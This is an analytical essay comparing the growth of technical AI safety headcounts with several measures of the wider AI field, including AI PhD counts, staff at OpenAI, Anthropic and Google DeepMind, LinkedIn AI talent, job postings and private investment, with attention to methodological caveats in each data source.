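The total grew by 22 percent in two years, or 10.5 percent a year. The reference count of technical safety researchers grew by 26 percent a year, so the safety share rises on this measure. The series ends in 2024 because the Computing Research Association's redesigned 2025 report presents specialties and jobs separately.

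The 2024 total leaves out 103 of the 545 AI graduates that departments reported. Of these, 24 went to other countries and 58 had no recorded location. The other 21 stayed in North America but were self-employed, unemployed, in the "other" category or in jobs their departments could not identify.

The growth figure is less certain than the table suggests, because the number of AI PhDs rose while the number of departments replying fell. AI PhDs per responding department rose 42 percent, from 2.0 to 2.8, but that is probably too high an estimate of growth. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* warns that larger, more research-intensive departments may reply more consistently, so the departments that stopped replying probably award fewer PhDs than the others. The true growth is likely between 22 and 42 percent. Even 42 percent in two years is only 19 percent a year, which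 is still slower than the growth in safety.

Data on master's degrees give another reason for caution. Siek and Batten report 17.6 percent fewer computing master's degrees in 2024 than in 2023, while federal data show 17 percent more in AI-related software subjects. The lists of subjects differ, but probably not enough to explain the opposite trends.

### Why federal data show six thousand

Stanford HAI also charts federal degree data, which show about 6,030 PhDs in "AI-software-related" subjects at American universities in 2024, nearly 14 times the 442 in the Taulbee series.

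Most of the gap comes from the definition of an AI PhD. Universities report degrees to the federal government by programme of study, not by thesis topic. A code for AI has existed since 2016, but very few universities use it, and most report AI students under general computing. Stanford HAI therefore adopted a January 2025 White House report's list of AI-relevant subjects, which includes computer programming and computational and applied mathematics.

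The list must extend well beyond AI, and even beyond computing. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*, American universities awarded only 2,595 research doctorates on any topic in computer and information sciences in 2024, and another 2,004 in mathematics and statistics.

| Count for 2024 | PhDs | Multiple of the row above |
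|---|---|---|
| AI PhDs with jobs in industry, academia or government, US and Canada | 442 | n/a |
| All AI PhDs from departments that replied | 545 | 1.2 |
| All computing PhDs from departments that replied | 2,352 | 4.3 |
| US PhDs in AI-software-related subjects | 6,030 | 2.6 |

The largest increase comes from adding computing graduates who did not specialise in AI. The last step adds graduates from departments that did not reply and from subjects outside computing, and removes 116 PhDs from Canadian departments. The total of 6,030 is a fair guess at how many new PhDs have a background that would let them move into AI, but it is far too high as a count of AI researchers.

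The National Center's own figures come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, which goes directly to graduates. More than 90 percent reply, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), so missing departments are much less of a problem. But the counts depend on which field label graduates choose. Doctorates in "artificial intelligence" rose 44 percent, from 205 in 2022 to 295 in 2024, while those in "data mining and machine learning" fell from 259 to 220. Together they grew only 11 percent. Some graduates who would once have chosen machine learning probably now choose AI.

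These estimates of growth over two years range from 11 to 44 percent. Technical safety grew by 59 percent over the same period at its reference rate, so its share of the field rose whichever estimate is right.

### 70.7 percent or 77 percent

Stanford HAI has published two figures for the share of 2022 AI PhDs who went into industry, both based on the same 280 people. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives 70.7 percent, and the 2026 edition gives 77 percent.

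280 / 396 = 70.7 percent

280 / 362 = 77.3 percent

The base of 362 includes only graduates with jobs in industry, academia or government. The base of 396 adds 34 who were self-employed or unemployed or whose departments chose "other". Both bases seem to exclude graduates with unknown jobs. The 2024 data confirm this. Siek and Batten's table has 463 AI PhDs in North America, including 4 with unknown jobs and 17 who were self-employed, unemployed or "other". Excluding only the 4 leaves 459, the base for the 62.75 percent on Stanford HAI's chart for that year. Excluding all 21 leaves 442, the base for the 65 percent in the text beside it.

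Either base is defensible, but a comparison over time has to use the same one throughout. Industry's share fell by 12 percentage points between 2022 and 2024 on the smaller base and by 8 on the larger one. Comparing 70.7 percent from the old edition with 65 percent from the new one mixes the two bases and gives a fall of less than 6 points.

Stanford HAI's summary of these data is also wrong to say that the share going to industry stayed flat and that all of the growth went to academia. The number going to industry stayed roughly flat, at 280 and then 288, but the share fell. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia.

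The shift towards academia may already be over. In a fixed group of 63 departments, the Computing Research Association found that industry's share of all new computing PhDs fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. "Industry" also includes jobs outside the AI industry. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that hedge funds can pay new PhDs more than $1 million, and a graduate who takes such a job counts as going into industry even if the job involves no AI research.

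### From yearly graduates to a pool of researchers

New PhDs are a flow and the safety headcount is a stock, so one remedy is to compare new PhDs with the number of people who enter safety work each year. Nobody seems to publish that number, and McAleese's two headcounts are not enough to work it out because they don't show how the growth was spread over the years between them. If technical safety gained 100 people every year, its gain per 100 new AI PhDs fell from 26 in 2023 to 23 in 2024. If it grew by a steady 26 percent a year, it gained 78 people in 2023 and 98 in 2024, and the ratio rose from 20 to 22. Both calculations also leave out people hired to replace those who left.

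The other remedy is to add up the graduates into a stock:

stock this year = (1 − share who leave) × stock last year + this year's graduates

Stanford HAI's series goes back to 2010 but has no figure for 2025. The calculation below uses an assumed 513 graduates for that year, 16.1 percent more than in 2024, because computer science doctorates as a whole grew by that much in the association's 63 departments.

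| Assumption | Stock in 2022 | Stock in 2025 | Growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates since 2010, nobody leaves | 2,561 | 3,904 | 1.52 |
| Graduates since 2010, 5% leave each year | 2,030 | 3,024 | 1.49 |
| As in the first row, plus 1,500 older PhDs | 4,061 | 5,404 | 1.33 |

The 1,500 older PhDs in the last row are ten earlier years of about 150 graduates each, a guess based on the early part of the series. This guess affects the result more than the leaving rate does, because the same number of new graduates adds proportionally less to a larger starting stock.

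All three multiples are well below the 2.0 for technical safety. Relative to the stock of AI PhDs, safety grew by 31 percent in the first row and 50 percent in the last. Dividing by yearly graduates instead of the stock gives 41 percent, in the middle of that range. The mismatch between stock and flow has little effect here because PhD output grew steadily and not very fast.

The first row shows about 15 technical safety researchers for every 100 AI PhDs in 2025. Like the ratios to NeurIPS registrations, this is not a percentage, because the stock of PhDs covers only departments that replied in two countries, while the safety count includes people anywhere, with or without a doctorate.

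### Students who chose AI before ChatGPT

PhD counts reflect decisions students made years earlier. Siek and Batten match each year's graduates to the students who started five years before, and Fortune mentions students who take up to seven. Most 2024 graduates probably chose their field between about 2018 and 2020. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and most students who applied after that will not graduate until 2028 or later. The growth in PhDs between 2022 and 2025 therefore includes almost none of the response to the recent boom.

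Applications respond faster. In the 63 departments, applications for computing PhDs rose 78 percent, from 19,913 in 2022 to 35,490 in 2025. That probably overstates the growth in applicants, since each person may now apply to more universities. The number of places did not keep up. Those departments took in 1,446 new computer science PhD students in 2025, down from a peak of 1,714 in 2021. The number of PhD graduates, like attendance at a full conference, is limited by capacity.

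The association attributes the record number of doctorates in 2025 to the large intakes of 2020 to 2022, and thinks the total may be at or near its peak. If it is right, the number of new AI PhDs could fall at the end of the decade even if the field keeps growing. The safety share would then rise on this measure without anyone new starting safety work. US immigration policy could have the same effect, because about half of the computer science doctorates awarded in 2025 went to students who were not US or Canadian residents.

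### Other countries and other degrees

Neither the Taulbee Survey nor the federal data include anyone who earned a PhD in Europe or China. Stanford HAI reproduces figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on PhDs in information and communication technologies, which include all kinds of computing. The nine European countries on its chart awarded about 4,220 of these PhDs in 2023, compared with 2,874 in the United States. The European total grew 9 percent in a year, and the US total grew 4 percent. The OECD figures leave out China and India, so they don't show how fast the world's supply of AI PhDs is growing. The North American multiple is a reasonable stand-in only if the rest of the world grew at a similar rate, and the European figures give some reason to doubt that.

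Counting doctorates leaves out much of the AI workforce. In *AI and Data Science Degrees in 2026* (2026), a survey by the recruitment firm Burtch Works, 52 percent of AI professionals had a master's as their highest degree and 21 percent had a bachelor's. The firm's sample may not be typical, so the combined share of about three quarters without a PhD is only a rough estimate.

Using master's degrees as the denominator reverses the result. American universities awarded 82 percent more master's degrees in AI-software-related subjects in 2024 than in 2022, while technical safety grew by 59 percent, so the safety share falls by about 13 percent. But much of the increase in degrees probably has little to do with AI. Most of it came in 2023, and the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* (2024) attributes that year's jump in computing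 master's degrees to two years of heavy enrolment after the pandemic.

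## Employment in AI companies and AI jobs

A count of employees includes the many AI workers without a doctorate, but it requires a decision about who is an AI worker.

The narrowest definition covers the staff of the companies that build the most advanced models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which together employed roughly 12,000 people in 2025. A wider definition covers anyone whose LinkedIn profile, published papers or software show AI skills, about half a million people outside China. The widest covers everyone in an AI-related occupation. Nobody appears to publish a headcount for that group, though the number of job adverts gives some idea of its size. The narrower groups don't fit entirely inside the wider ones. For example, an accountant at OpenAI belongs to the narrowest group without having any AI skills.

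### Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI companies rarely publish staff numbers, so outsiders compile them from scattered sources. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, runs a database called *AI companies* that aims to count full-time, permanent staff using company statements and established news outlets. By September 2025 it had 40 staff counts for seven companies, but 16 of the counts covered only a named division, according to *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025). *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 LessWrong post, instead uses mostly estimates from market research firms such as PitchBook and RocketReach, which do not always explain their methods.

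The post also reports the growth rates implied by Epoch AI's data, with projections for 2027. Working backward from those projections at the same rates gives approximate headcounts for September 2025.

| Company | Staff, market research | Growth per year | Staff, Epoch AI data | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7,400 | 2.0x | about 2,900 | 1.7x |
| Anthropic | 2,300 | 2.4x | about 2,000 | 3.0x |
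| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4x | n/a | n/a |

The two sources roughly agree on Anthropic but differ by a factor of 2.5 on OpenAI, where the lower figure is almost certainly closer to the truth. When OpenAI's board removed CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, news organisations reported that over 700 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave with him. Extrapolating the market research trend back from 7,400 gives about 2,100 employees at that date. The market research also puts OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, while Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still well behind it. The three market research figures add up to 16,400, about 50% more than the roughly 11,000 that Olson gave six months later for these companies and xAI combined. Market research firms sometimes scrape LinkedIn, so they may be counting contractors and former employees.

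These figures can be used to check a claim, quoted by a reader discussing McAleese's headcounts, that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

| Date | OpenAI staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 52 | Tax return, everyone employed during the year |
| 2021 | about 300 | The claim itself |
| November 2023 | about 770 | News reports |
| September 2025 | about 2,900 | Worked back from Epoch AI's growth rate |

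The figures support the claim of tenfold growth in four years, or 78 percent a year. Steady growth from 52 at the end of 2016 to 770 in November 2023 would have reached 300 in the middle of 2021, and the 2025 figure is within a few percent of 3,000.

The reference window starts in 2022, but the series has no count for that year. Steady growth between 2021 and November 2023 would put OpenAI at about 450 people in September 2022. You et al. quote a report that the company expected to spend $89 million on staff that year, which would be a plausible $200,000 or so each for 450 people. On that estimate, OpenAI's staff grew about 6.4-fold from 2022 to 2025. For Anthropic, only the growth rate is available. Tripling every year implies about 75 people in September 2022 and 27-fold growth by 2025, which mostly reflects how small the company was a year after its founding.

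Google DeepMind's growth is the hardest of the three to measure. The post's growth rate of 1.4x a year implies about 2,440 staff in 2022, but that rate is based on little data, half of it from a single source. Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in 2023. Google Brain's staff were already working on AI at Google, so part of the apparent growth probably comes from transfers within the company.

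The three companies together had about 2,965 staff in 2022 and 11,600 in 2025, a multiple of 3.9. If Google's two groups together already had 6,700 people in 2022, the multiple is only 1.6. Because technical safety doubled, its share fell in the first case and rose in the second. The share would be unchanged if Google's combined AI research staff grew 27 percent over the three years, and the published series does not show whether it grew by more than that.

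Staff counts also go out of date quickly. To calculate revenue per employee, Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept hiring at the average pace of the previous six months, because nobody had reported newer figures. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 (Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026)), and listed companies normally publish a headcount every year, so its data should improve.

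### Researchers and sales staff

OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022. By August 2025, its annualized revenue had reached $13 billion, according to Epoch AI. A company growing this fast has to hire people to sell its products, support customers, negotiate contracts and run payroll. These employees add to the headcount, but few of them do research.

None of the three companies seems to publish a breakdown of its staff by function, so the nearest evidence is their job postings. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the open roles on the companies' hiring pages in early March 2026 and compared them with those from a year earlier.

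| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related, 2025 | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category of open roles at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the increase was in technical jobs helping customers use AI in their own businesses. These jobs rose from 5 to 11 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI.

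Suppose half of OpenAI's 2,900 employees in 2025 did research, and the company then hired another 2,000 people in the same mix of roles as its 2026 job listings, with nobody leaving. Total staff would grow by 69 percent, but research staff by only 10 percent. The one-half share is made up for illustration, and Denain and Hutcheson warn that listings are a poor guide to hiring, since one advert for a research engineer may lead to ten hires or none. Some engineers outside the research category also build and train models. Even so, it is fairly clear that total staff would grow faster than research staff.

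The same arithmetic limits how much the shift can explain between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's total staff grew 6.4 times while technical safety doubled. For safety to have kept pace with OpenAI's researchers, the research share of OpenAI's staff must have fallen by more than two thirds, for example from 75 percent to 23 percent. That is possible for a research lab that turned into a consumer business, but it would be a very large change in three years. More likely, safety also lost ground to OpenAI's researchers, though by less than the total staff figures suggest.

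Comparing headcounts between companies has a similar problem. Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind's headcount of 6,700 excludes those salespeople, while OpenAI's headcount includes their equivalents. Epoch AI warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The number of research staff would be a better denominator than total staff, but it would still leave out the growth in capital spending per employee and the research that AI agents now do.

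Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page includes a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, which should make it possible to track the mix of roles from now on.

### People with AI skills

The largest count of individuals comes from Zeki, a firm that identifies AI talent from public output such as research papers, data repositories and new models. Stanford HAI published Zeki's 2025 figures for 21 countries. The United States has 220,520 of these authors and inventors, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The 21 countries together have about 523,000. China is not included, although it publishes more AI research than any other country, so the world total must be much higher.

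Zeki's data also show how much a count of AI doctorates leaves out. About 93,000 of the people it identified in the United States, or 42 percent, have a PhD. The Taulbee series records fewer than 4,000 AI PhDs in total from 2010 to 2025. The rest of the PhD holders Zeki identified must have graduated before 2010 or fallen outside what the survey records as AI.

Stanford HAI gives Zeki's totals only for 2025, so they can't be used to calculate growth. Based on those totals, there are about 0.11 technical safety researchers for every 100 AI authors and inventors, or one for every 870.

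LinkedIn has a measure that does cover earlier years. It is the share of LinkedIn members in each country whose profiles qualify them as AI talent. Israel had the highest share in 2025, at 2.1 percent, followed by Singapore at 1.8 percent. In the United States, about 1.1 percent of male members and 0.6 percent of female members counted as AI talent.

Stanford HAI's chart shows that this proportion rose by at least 75 percent between 2019 and 2025 in the 15 countries with the fastest growth, from 121 percent in the United Arab Emirates to 75 percent in Turkey. Stanford HAI writes that it rose by at least 75 percent in every country in the sample, but countries missing from the chart, including the United States, presumably had slower growth.

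If so, the American growth multiple from 2022 to 2025 was below 1.75 even if all of the increase came after 2022, and below 1.32 if growth was steady. Both are less than the multiple of 2.0 for technical safety, so the safety share rose on this measure.

LinkedIn's figure is a proportion of members, however, so the number of AI workers also depends on how many members there are. At the steady rate, American membership would need to have grown by more than half in three years to cancel the rise in the safety share, which is unlikely because most American professionals had already joined by 2022. But people also add AI skills to their profiles when employers start looking for those skills. This inflates the measured growth of AI talent, so the true rise in the safety share is probably larger.

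### Jobs that ask for AI skills

Government statistics generally classify people by occupation, such as software developer or statistician, and many people in those jobs don't work on AI. This may be why a headcount of AI-related occupations is hard to find. Lightcast, a labour market data company, instead measures demand by searching job adverts for AI skills. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, AI postings made up 2.56 percent of American job adverts in 2025, compared with 4.69 percent in Singapore and 1.93 percent in the United Kingdom.

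The report does not state the American total of AI job postings, but California's 170,881 were 17.18 percent of it, which implies a total of about 995,000. Many of those jobs have little to do with building AI. Nearly 150,000 of the postings asked for project management, and AI skills appeared in 1.3 percent of postings in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. A bank's posting for an analyst who can work with AI tools counts the same as a laboratory's posting for someone to train a model.

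Postings are a flow, and they seem to have grown quickly in recent years. From 2024 to 2025, the AI share of adverts rose in all 15 sectors that Lightcast tracks, and by more than 30 percent in 13 of them. In the information sector, which includes software publishers, the share rose from 7.8 to 13.2 percent. Mentions of Python, the programming language AI adverts request most often, rose by almost 30 percent. Technical safety grew by about 26 percent a year, so it probably grew slightly more slowly than AI postings in 2025.

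That covers only one of the three years. Stanford HAI's chart of the American series starts in 2014 but labels only the 2025 value. Lightcast revises its historical counts, so taking a 2022 value from an older edition would mix two versions of the data. LinkedIn's proportion is therefore the broadest series that allows a comparison across all three years.

### Safety compared with the narrowest and broadest series

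The table divides the growth of the reference safety count by the growth of each series.

| Denominator | 2022 | 2025 | Growth multiple | Change in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic staff | 525 | 4,900 | 9.3 | −79% |
| The same, plus Google DeepMind | 2,965 | 11,600 | 3.9 | −49% |
| The same, if Google's AI staff did not grow | 7,225 | 11,600 | 1.6 | +25% |
| AI talent as a share of US LinkedIn members | n/a | n/a | below 1.75 | above +14% |

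AI safety shrank by almost four fifths relative to staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but grew by at least a seventh relative to American AI talent on LinkedIn. McAleese's count of all safety work grew by a factor of 2.75, and using it makes the fall relative to the three companies 30 percent instead of 49 percent.

Headcount at the leading AI companies grew faster than the number of AI workers, mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic were small in 2022 and hired many people who already worked in AI elsewhere. An AI engineer who moved from a university to Anthropic added to the company's headcount but not to the number of AI workers. A count of the leading companies' staff therefore shows how fast work is concentrating in those companies, while a count of AI talent is closer to the size of the field.

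A second problem with the company series is that most of the 600 safety researchers work outside these companies. The technical safety FTEs that McAleese listed inside them were about 2 percent of staff at Anthropic, 0.4 percent at Google DeepMind and 0.5 percent at OpenAI in 2025, or 0.7 percent across all three. Neither his count nor Olson's has an equivalent for 2022, so they don't show whether the companies' own safety shares rose or fell.

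### What the companies publish

Publication records go back further than these staff counts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis posted on a personal website in January, collected the title and date of every item on OpenAI's and Anthropic's research blogs and in Google DeepMind's publications index.

| Company | Items | Years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts | 2016–2025 |
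| Anthropic | 86 blog posts | 2021–2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers | 2023–2025 |

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each title and estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance of an item being about safety changed over time, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

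Anthropic's safety share fell, which the author calls a very robust trend and the biggest surprise in the data. OpenAI's share rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging the two companies afresh by what they publish today might rank them equal.

The author's main caveat is that the method counts every item equally, although items mean different things at each company. A blog post on a company's front page is a bigger event than an entry in an index of papers, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about what it posts than Anthropic. The author therefore thinks that Google DeepMind's share comes closest of the three to the share of researchers' time spent on safety. Anthropic's share may also have fallen because the teams behind products such as Claude Code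 started posting more, which would lower the safety share of posts even if the same proportion of staff worked on safety.

The small numbers are another weakness. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so one extra safety post changes a typical year's share by well over ten percentage points. Titles are also weaker evidence of a paper's subject than the abstracts that Silva and Oduro used.

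Secrecy could distort the trend too. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, dataset sizes or parameter counts for several of their largest models. If companies withhold more of their capabilities research but keep publishing safety work, the safety share of their publications will rise even if their mix of research stays the same. This could account for some of the rise at OpenAI. It makes Anthropic's fall harder to dismiss, because this kind of secrecy would have pushed its share up. The author suggests repeating the exercise with preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Preprints are more uniform than blog posts and would bring in companies that lack a well-organized index of their publications, but they would still miss unpublished research.

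## Private investment in AI companies

A staff count leaves out AI companies' other spending, such as on computing power. To include this spending, people often use private investment, the money that venture capital firms, private equity firms and other investors put into companies. The best-known series is in Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, which takes its data from Quid, a firm that searches large business databases.

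### How Quid builds the series

Quid holds profiles of more than 8 million public and private companies. Most of the data come from Capital IQ, a financial database, and Quid fills gaps with data from Crunchbase, which has more on young start-ups. According to Stanford HAI, a company is included in the AI set if its business description or website contains "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". The private investment series covers companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013.

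Stanford HAI also publishes a larger total, called corporate investment, which adds three other kinds of deal.

| Deal | What happens | Who mostly gets the money | 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | A company sells new shares or debt to chosen investors | The company | 344.7 |
| Merger or acquisition | A buyer takes more than half of the existing ownership | The previous owners | 214.4 |
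| Minority stake | A buyer takes less than half of the existing ownership | The previous owners | 22.6, with public offerings |
| Public offering | A company sells shares to the public | The company | (see above) |

Private investment is a better guide to the field's resources than total corporate investment, which includes acquisitions. When one company buys another, the money goes to the old shareholders and doesn't fund research. The largest deal in the 2022 corporate total was Microsoft's $19.8 billion acquisition of Nuance, a speech recognition company.

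The corporate total excludes the money that listed companies spend on their own AI work, but it includes purchases of listed companies. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the series, describes it as excluding publicly traded companies, yet the five largest acquisitions of 2022, including Nuance, were all purchases of listed companies. The total probably also misses some deals between companies. In July 2025, for example, Google hired key staff from the coding start-up Windsurf and agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees, which fits none of the four categories.

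### The yearly figures and their revisions

These are the figures in the 2026 edition, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Private investment | All corporate investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 |

Stanford HAI writes in its chapter highlights that private investment grew fastest in 2025, at 127.5 percent, but its chart shows that acquisitions grew by 132.6 percent and the total by 129.9 percent.

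Older editions give different figures for the same years because Quid keeps adding companies to its database and raises a year's figure when it finds an old deal. The 2021 figure has changed most. It was about $93.5 billion in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, $125.4 billion in the 2023 edition, $132.4 billion in the 2024 edition, and $145.4 billion from the 2025 edition onwards.

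| Investment year | First published | 2026 edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 93.5 | 145.4 | +56% |
| 2022 | 91.9 | 113.0 | +23% |
| 2023 | 96.0 | 104.3 | +9% |
| 2024 | 150.8 | 151.5 | +0.5% |

Figures for older years have had more time to be revised upward, but the revisions have also become smaller. Quid raised the 2021 figure by 34 percent within a year of publishing it, and the 2024 figure by half a percent. The 2025 figure is new and may still rise, though probably not by much, given the recent revisions.

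Taking each year's figure from that year's edition gives the wrong growth. Private investment in 2025 is 3.75 times the first published figure for 2022, but only 3.05 times the 2022 figure in the 2026 edition. Mixing editions also hides most of the 2022 slump, when investment fell by 22 percent in the current series but by only 2 percent between the first published figures for 2021 and 2022.

### Technical safety researchers per billion dollars

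The table uses McAleese's technical headcounts for 2022 and 2025 and fills in the years between by assuming steady growth.

| Year | Technical safety FTEs | Private investment, $ billion | FTEs per $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 113.0 | 2.65 |
| 2023 | 378 | 104.3 | 3.62 |
| 2024 | 476 | 151.5 | 3.14 |
| 2025 | 600 | 344.7 | 1.74 |

From 2022 to 2024, private investment grew by a factor of 1.34 and technical safety by about 1.59, so the ratio of safety to investment rose by 18 percent. Someone doing this calculation at the end of 2024 would have reported that safety was gaining ground. In 2025 investment more than doubled, and the ratio fell to 34 percent below its 2022 level.

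The result depends on which measures of safety work and investment are compared. If all safety work is counted, which grew by a factor of 2.75, the fall relative to private investment shrinks to 10 percent. Corporate investment grew by a factor of only 2.30, because acquisitions were already high in 2022. Relative to corporate investment, technical safety fell by 13 percent and all safety work rose by 20 percent.

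Inflation accounts for a small part of the fall in the safety ratio. Our World in Data converts the corporate series into 2021 dollars with the US consumer price index, since nobody publishes a price index for what AI companies buy. It notes that the adjusted figures show what else the money could have bought, not how much AI it bought. Consumer prices rose by roughly 10 percent between 2022 and 2025, so adjusting for them would reduce the private investment multiple to about 2.8 and the fall in the safety ratio to 28 percent.

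### Safety funding per thousand dollars invested

Dividing dollars by dollars removes the problem of prices. Donors gave an estimated $110 million to AI safety in 2022 and $554 million in 2025, though both figures are rough. That was 97 cents for every $1,000 that investors put into AI companies in 2022, and $1.61 in 2025. The safety share therefore rose by 65 percent, whereas it fell when measured by headcount.

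The change in share depends heavily on the incomplete 2022 estimate. If the true figure was $182 million, the share did not change, and an error of that size is quite possible. The donation figures also leave out safety work that investors fund inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The headcount result deserves more weight because its data are better, even though its units are weaker.

### A few giant rounds

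Private investment more than doubled in 2025 because there were 56 percent more funding rounds than in 2024 and the average round was 46 percent larger, at $66.5 million. Very large rounds raise that average, so it is a poor guide to what a typical company raised. OpenAI's $40 billion round was 12 percent of the world total, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September.

The table shows how the number of rounds of each size changed from 2022 to 2025. The 2022 counts come from Stanford HAI's 2024 edition and the 2025 counts from the 2026 edition, so the true multiples may be slightly lower if rounds were later added to the 2022 data.

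| Size of round | 2022 | 2025 | Growth multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 7 | 28 | 4.0 |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 6 | 30 | 5.0 |
| $100 million to $500 million | 187 | 286 | 1.5 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 260 | 373 | 1.4 |
| Under $50 million | 2,840 | 4,464 | 1.6 |
| Undisclosed | 694 | 324 | 0.5 |

Technical safety doubled, growing faster than the number of funding rounds in every size band below $500 million. Only the number of very large rounds grew faster.

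Stanford HAI does not give totals by round size, so the amount those large rounds raised has to be estimated. Its 2023 edition lists six rounds above $1 billion in 2022, which raised $10.0 billion, or 11 percent of the total it reported then. The other rounds of known size averaged about $27 million. If rounds below $1 billion averaged the same in 2025, they raised about $141 billion, and the 28 largest raised the remaining $204 billion. The average was probably a little higher, because rounds of $500 million to $1 billion had become more common, but the 28 largest must still have raised more than half of the money.

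Without the billion-dollar rounds, private investment grew by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 and the safety ratio rose, so the whole fall in the ratio comes from a handful of companies. Whether that makes the fall misleading depends on what the ratio is used for. Those companies build the most capable models, so they matter most to someone worried about such models. But total investment is close to useless as a guide to how many firms and people are joining the field.

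Rounds of undisclosed size also exaggerate the growth. Quid adds nothing to the total for them, and they fell from 17 percent of all rounds in 2022 to 6 percent in 2025. If they had been as large as the average disclosed round, including them would lower the growth multiple from 3.05 to about 2.7. They were probably smaller, which would make the correction smaller.

### Money that companies have not yet spent

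Funding depends on what investors expect a company to be worth, and those expectations can change independently of the amount of AI work being done. Private investment fell by 28 percent between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, and no measure of people or papers shows a comparable drop. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made investors more cautious about start-ups of every kind.

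Companies also spend the money later than they raise it. If every company spent its money evenly over the year of the round and the next two years, spending in 2022 would come from the rounds of 2020 (when private investment was $73.8 billion), 2021 and 2022.

spending in 2022 = (73.8 + 145.4 + 113.0) / 3 = $110.7 billion

spending in 2025 = (104.3 + 151.5 + 344.7) / 3 = $200.2 billion

On this assumption, spending grew by a factor of 1.81, and technical safety rose 11 percent, from 2.7 to 3.0 FTEs per billion dollars. The three-year period is a guess. OpenAI and Anthropic probably spend faster, and some smaller firms more slowly. But the timing of spending alone can reverse the result.

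If investors put in the same amount in 2026 as in 2025, the 2025 money would still be there and spending would reach $280 billion. Technical safety would have to grow by 40 percent that year to keep up, compared with its usual rate of 26 percent.

### Companies that only apply AI

Searching company descriptions for "AI" finds many firms that build no AI models. The largest private round in Quid's 2022 data, $2.54 billion, went to GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars, which had another round of $1.11 billion. The other rounds above $1 billion went to the weapons maker Anduril, the business software company Celonis, a South Korean drug developer called Idience ($2.15 billion) and an Argentine drone company called Uali ($1.5 billion). Anthropic, which does build AI models, had a round of $580 million that year.

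The figures for Idience and Uali are probably mistakes. Uali alone would account for nearly all of the $1.52 billion that Quid recorded for Argentina, and both sums would be extremely large for companies of that kind. Quid may have misread a currency or a unit. If the errors are still in the series, it overstates the 2022 total by about 3 percent and slightly understates growth since then.

By 2025 private investment had shifted towards companies that build AI. The largest category, which combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, received $143.2 billion, or 42 percent of the total. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, received $170.9 billion. The 2025 edition implies that generative AI received only about $4 billion in 2022.

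Generative AI supplied over 70 percent of the growth in private investment. The rest of private investment grew 1.6-fold, from about $109 billion to $174 billion. The ratio of technical safety to this remainder rose by a quarter, while its ratio to generative AI investment fell by more than 90 percent. The split between generative AI and the rest is rough, because Quid finds generative AI companies by searching for that phrase, and few companies used it before 2022.

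Relabelling affects the whole series as well. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) notes that the counts are based on keyword searches of company descriptions and websites. A payroll software firm that added "AI-powered" to its home page in 2024 now counts as an AI company, and every dollar it raises counts as AI investment. The number of newly funded AI companies rose 71 percent in 2025, to 3,499, and some of them surely entered the count this way, though nobody has measured how many.

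### State money and in-house research

The Chinese government invests in AI through guidance funds, which the state sets up to make a profit and advance its industrial policy. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Quid's total for private AI investment in China is smaller, at $131.8 billion from 2013 to 2025. Quid records some stakes held by governments, so its figures may already include a little of the state money.

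There is no yearly series for the guidance funds, so their effect on growth is unknown, but adding a steady sum to both ends of the window would lower the multiple. Adding $20 billion a year, for example, lowers it from 3.05 to 2.74. The multiple would rise only if China's state spending had grown faster than private investment. Nearly all of the growth in Quid's data came from the United States, which received $285.9 billion in 2025, or 83 percent of the world total, up from about half in 2022.

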